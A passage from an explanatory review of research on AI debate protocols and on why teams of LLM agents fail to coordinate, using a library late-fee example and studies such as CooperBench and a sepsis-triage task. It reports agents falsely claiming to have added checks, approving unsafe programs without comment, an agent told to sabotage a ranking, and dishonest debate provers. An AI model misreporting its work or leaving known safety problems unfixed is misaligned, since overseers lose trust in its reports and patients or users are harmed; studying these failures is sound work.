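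The full protocol also gives rewards in earlier rounds, but later rewards count for more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average keep a dishonest prover from gaining, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win against any estimator if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The library argument is much less stable, because it fails if any one step is false. The protocol may therefore reject some correct arguments. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three people who later became co-authors found and fixed.

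These rules leave little room for parallel monologue, because Bob has to respond to every claim and Alice has to take a position on a particular estimate. But a model can follow the format without contributing anything useful. Guan and Hou (2026) found this in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained small Llama models to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions.

The estimator did not reliably improve, and in a sample debate it gave almost every claim a probability near 50%. The prover barely changed its behaviour. Its smaller claims also drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, so checking them revealed little about the original answer. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what models learn, and don't think it refutes the protocol. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their debates were short, so the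 experiment can't show whether stronger models would learn to give useful answers under the same rules.

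## What this means for teams of agents that work together

A team of agents has to finish a product rather than convince a judge, and a single ignored message can spoil that product. Sometimes the only result is wasted work, as when two agents write the same function. Other mistakes are harder to notice because each agent's part looks fine until someone puts the parts together.

Suppose four agents are writing a program that charges a library's late fees. A manager assigns the tasks, A writes the code that stores due dates, B writes the code that calculates fees, and T tests the result. A's code stores 3 April as "03/04", with the day first. B's code expects the month first, so it reads the date as 4 March. T runs the two parts together and posts to everyone: "The program starts charging on 4 March for a book due on 3 April. The two parts use different date orders."

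Agent A reports that date storage is finished and all its tests pass. Agent B reports the same for fee calculation. Both reports are true, and the manager closes the project. But a member who returns a book on its due date now pays 30 days of late fees.

The team can also fail if both agents act on the warning. Suppose A changes its part to write the month first, B changes its part to read the day first, and neither mentions it. A now stores 3 April as "04/03", which B's code reads as 4 March, so the fee is as wrong as before. A reply as short as "I'll change mine. B, leave yours" would have prevented this.

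### How often failed teams ignore a message

Ignored messages make up a small share of recorded failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read more than 150 transcripts from agent teams, many of which were writing software. They sorted the failures into 14 types and built an LLM labeller to find them in more transcripts. In the October 2025 version, which covers 1,642 transcripts, ignoring another agent's input accounted for 1.90% of failures, withholding information for 0.85%, and failing to ask for clarification for 6.80%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

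These figures probably understate the problem for teams that organise themselves. Several of the systems pass work along a fixed route, for example from a designer to a programmer to a tester, so most messages have a recipient whose job is to use them. Those agents also share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep private information, and finds that the failure to ask questions is worse among them. It also adds a failure with no counterpart in the older list, where the other agents never discover that one of them has a useful ability.

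### Two agents, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that had no set procedure to follow. Two agents each added a feature to the same program, working in separate copies that the researchers merged at the end. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other at any time, and the benchmark software put each message into the recipient's next prompt, so unseen messages can't explain much of what went wrong.

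Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Larger teams apparently had more trouble coordinating, and they probably also had more features to get right, one for each extra agent. If the extra features were the only cause and failed independently, success would have fallen from 68.6% to only about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

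Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 26% of them to communication failures, such as unanswered questions. In one run, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer, and both kept working from assumptions that might be incompatible. In another 32% of the failed runs, an agent broke a commitment, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the merged code.

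In the largest group of runs, at 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. A polite reply from the second agent would not have helped unless it also changed its plans. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar problem, "deficient theory of mind", among six ways such systems fail.

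Khatua and colleagues found no significant difference in success between pairs of agents that could send messages and pairs that couldn't, even though agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when both agents edit the same lines. Runs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. A and B could have divided the library's files perfectly and still read dates in different orders.

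Agents can also keep talking long after the conversation has stopped being useful. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, asked a designer agent and a programmer agent to write a mathematical game about Fibonacci numbers, and let them talk for up to 10,000 iterations. The researchers tried 12 pairings of open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

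Four pairs began with a correct program, but only the pair of DeepSeek-R1 copies kept it, although they spent 7,655 iterations repeating themselves. The other three lost it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations, mostly because the designer moved on to a related topic. The remaining eight pairs never had a correct program. Two copies of Gemma 3 ended by saying goodbye to each other.

The prompts may explain some of this. The programmer had to respond with only code, without comments or explanations, which left little room to question a design, and neither agent was told to stop once the game worked. Basu and colleagues also measured alignment between the two roles by counting shared wording, so pairs that copied each other word for word got the highest possible score. The study used a single task and two runs per pair, so it illustrates these failures better than it shows which models work well together.

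### Facts that only one agent has

Sometimes the agent that has the decisive fact never mentions it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studied this with a test from social psychology called a hidden profile. Every member of a group gets the same misleading facts, plus a private fact that the others need.

In one task, four agents choose among three places of safety. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows a different one of these facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these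 four facts count against the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which still has a driveway.

The agents don't know that their information differs. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, accuracy after discussion was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve them with full information.

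People also struggle with hidden profiles. On three of the tasks, people reached 38.5% accuracy after discussion, compared with 60.4% for those who had all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found that human groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member has.

Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

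| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange key facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent's first message includes all it knows | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. They failed mainly because they neither shared what they knew nor asked what the others knew. In the third procedure, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Posting everything would be impractical if each agent had thousands of files, but this procedure doesn't require it.

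The gains are probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because these 18 were unusually hard for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 55.0% in free discussion across all 65 tasks. Adding an agent told to dissent had mixed effects. On three tasks, one dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Teams that overrule their expert

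A team may waste knowledge even when it knows who has it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent had the official expert advice. The researchers added up how many places each item was from its position in the expert ranking, then compared the team's error with that of the informed agent working alone:

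gap = (team's error − expert's error) ÷ expert's error

If the expert agent's ranking is off by 20 places in total and the team's by 31, the gap is 55%. In the yacht exercise, the average gap was 55.6% when the team didn't know which agent was the expert and 58.6% when it did.

The other agents engaged with the expert but gave its knowledge too little weight. In one discussion, the expert argued against ranking a heating unit higher, because the spacesuits controlled temperature and the crew would be on the light side of the moon. Another agent acknowledged these points and then proposed a compromise that put the unit eighth. In the moon exercise, teams that compromised more tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.55). Since these agents already responded to the expert, telling them to answer one another would not solve the problem. Their habit of compromising did help in one way,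 because it meant that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

Telling agents who knows what may help more when each agent has part of the answer. When Pappu and colleagues divided the facts about four election candidates among the agents and told the team which agent was the expert on each candidate, the gap fell from 66.0% to 17.3%, though both figures are imprecise.

These exercises used two small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. For five sets of test questions, the researchers used teams drawn from models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored only 0.5 to 2 percentage points below their best member on four of the sets, and 10.5 points below on the fifth, a maths test. The larger shortfalls the researchers report, 6.3% to 41.1%, are relative to an ideal team that always picks a member with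 the right answer.

### Problems that belong to no one

T's warning failed partly because fixing the dates was neither A's job nor B's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of gap with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders wrote their parts in a shared workspace but couldn't message one another.

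In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

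Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. These results suggest that a model's ability is a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will work.

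In an LLM's review of the transcripts from the sepsis runs, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. An agent might instead leave the problem to another agent, argue that it didn't need fixing, or approve the work without comment. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. It differs from free-riding for a reward because an agent that keeps to its own part may be following its instructions.

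Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender, and the 16% could be due to chance. Even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, since the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The LLM that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

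The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams. The table shows how many percentage points some of these added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
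| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable arrangement, but neither was dependable alone. The lead's gain on the recommender and the group chat's gain on sepsis could both be due to chance. The chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but didn't help Opus 4.6.

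Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder on the sepsis task to take responsibility for safety didn't work either. Each agent could still leave safety to another, as with a message sent to everyone. If the library's manager had made T the lead, T could have corrected the date format itself instead of posting a warning for others to act on.

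### Coordination without conversation

The ordinary teams in that experiment exchanged no messages but still produced programs that the researchers could run and score. The manager's division of the work and the shared files provided much of the coordination that would otherwise have required conversation. The safety lead could also edit the files directly, without first persuading the other coders to make a change.

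In the library, both problems could have been prevented without any agent writing a reply. One line in a shared file, "Write all dates as year-month-day", could have prevented the mistake. So could an automatic test that enters a book due on 3 April and checks the fee, because A and B could not then have reported that everything passed. A task list would have prevented the double repair if agents had to claim a problem before changing any code.

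The agents that Khatua and colleagues studied lacked such aids and couldn't see each other's copies of the program, so each had to trust its partner's account of what it had done. Successful pairs tended to give each other precise details, such as the exact lines each agent would edit. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should also paste in the definitions their partner's code depends on, and check that the parts fit before declaring the work safe. They didn't test whether this helps.

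How much agents need to talk also depends on how closely their tasks are connected. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that teams tend to help when the work divides into separate parts, but can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the others. If ten agents each translate a different leaflet, they have little to discuss, and few messages between them may mean the manager divided the work well.

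Agents on a team can also act on a warning without replying to it. If one agent warns another about a date format and the second agent silently fixes it, the fix will appear only in the next version of the file.

Shared files still depend on what agents put in them. A test catches only the kinds of mistakes it checks for, and a specification can't include a fact its author never learned. If the agent that knows about the dam doesn't write that down, the others can read every shared file carefully and still send people across the bridge.
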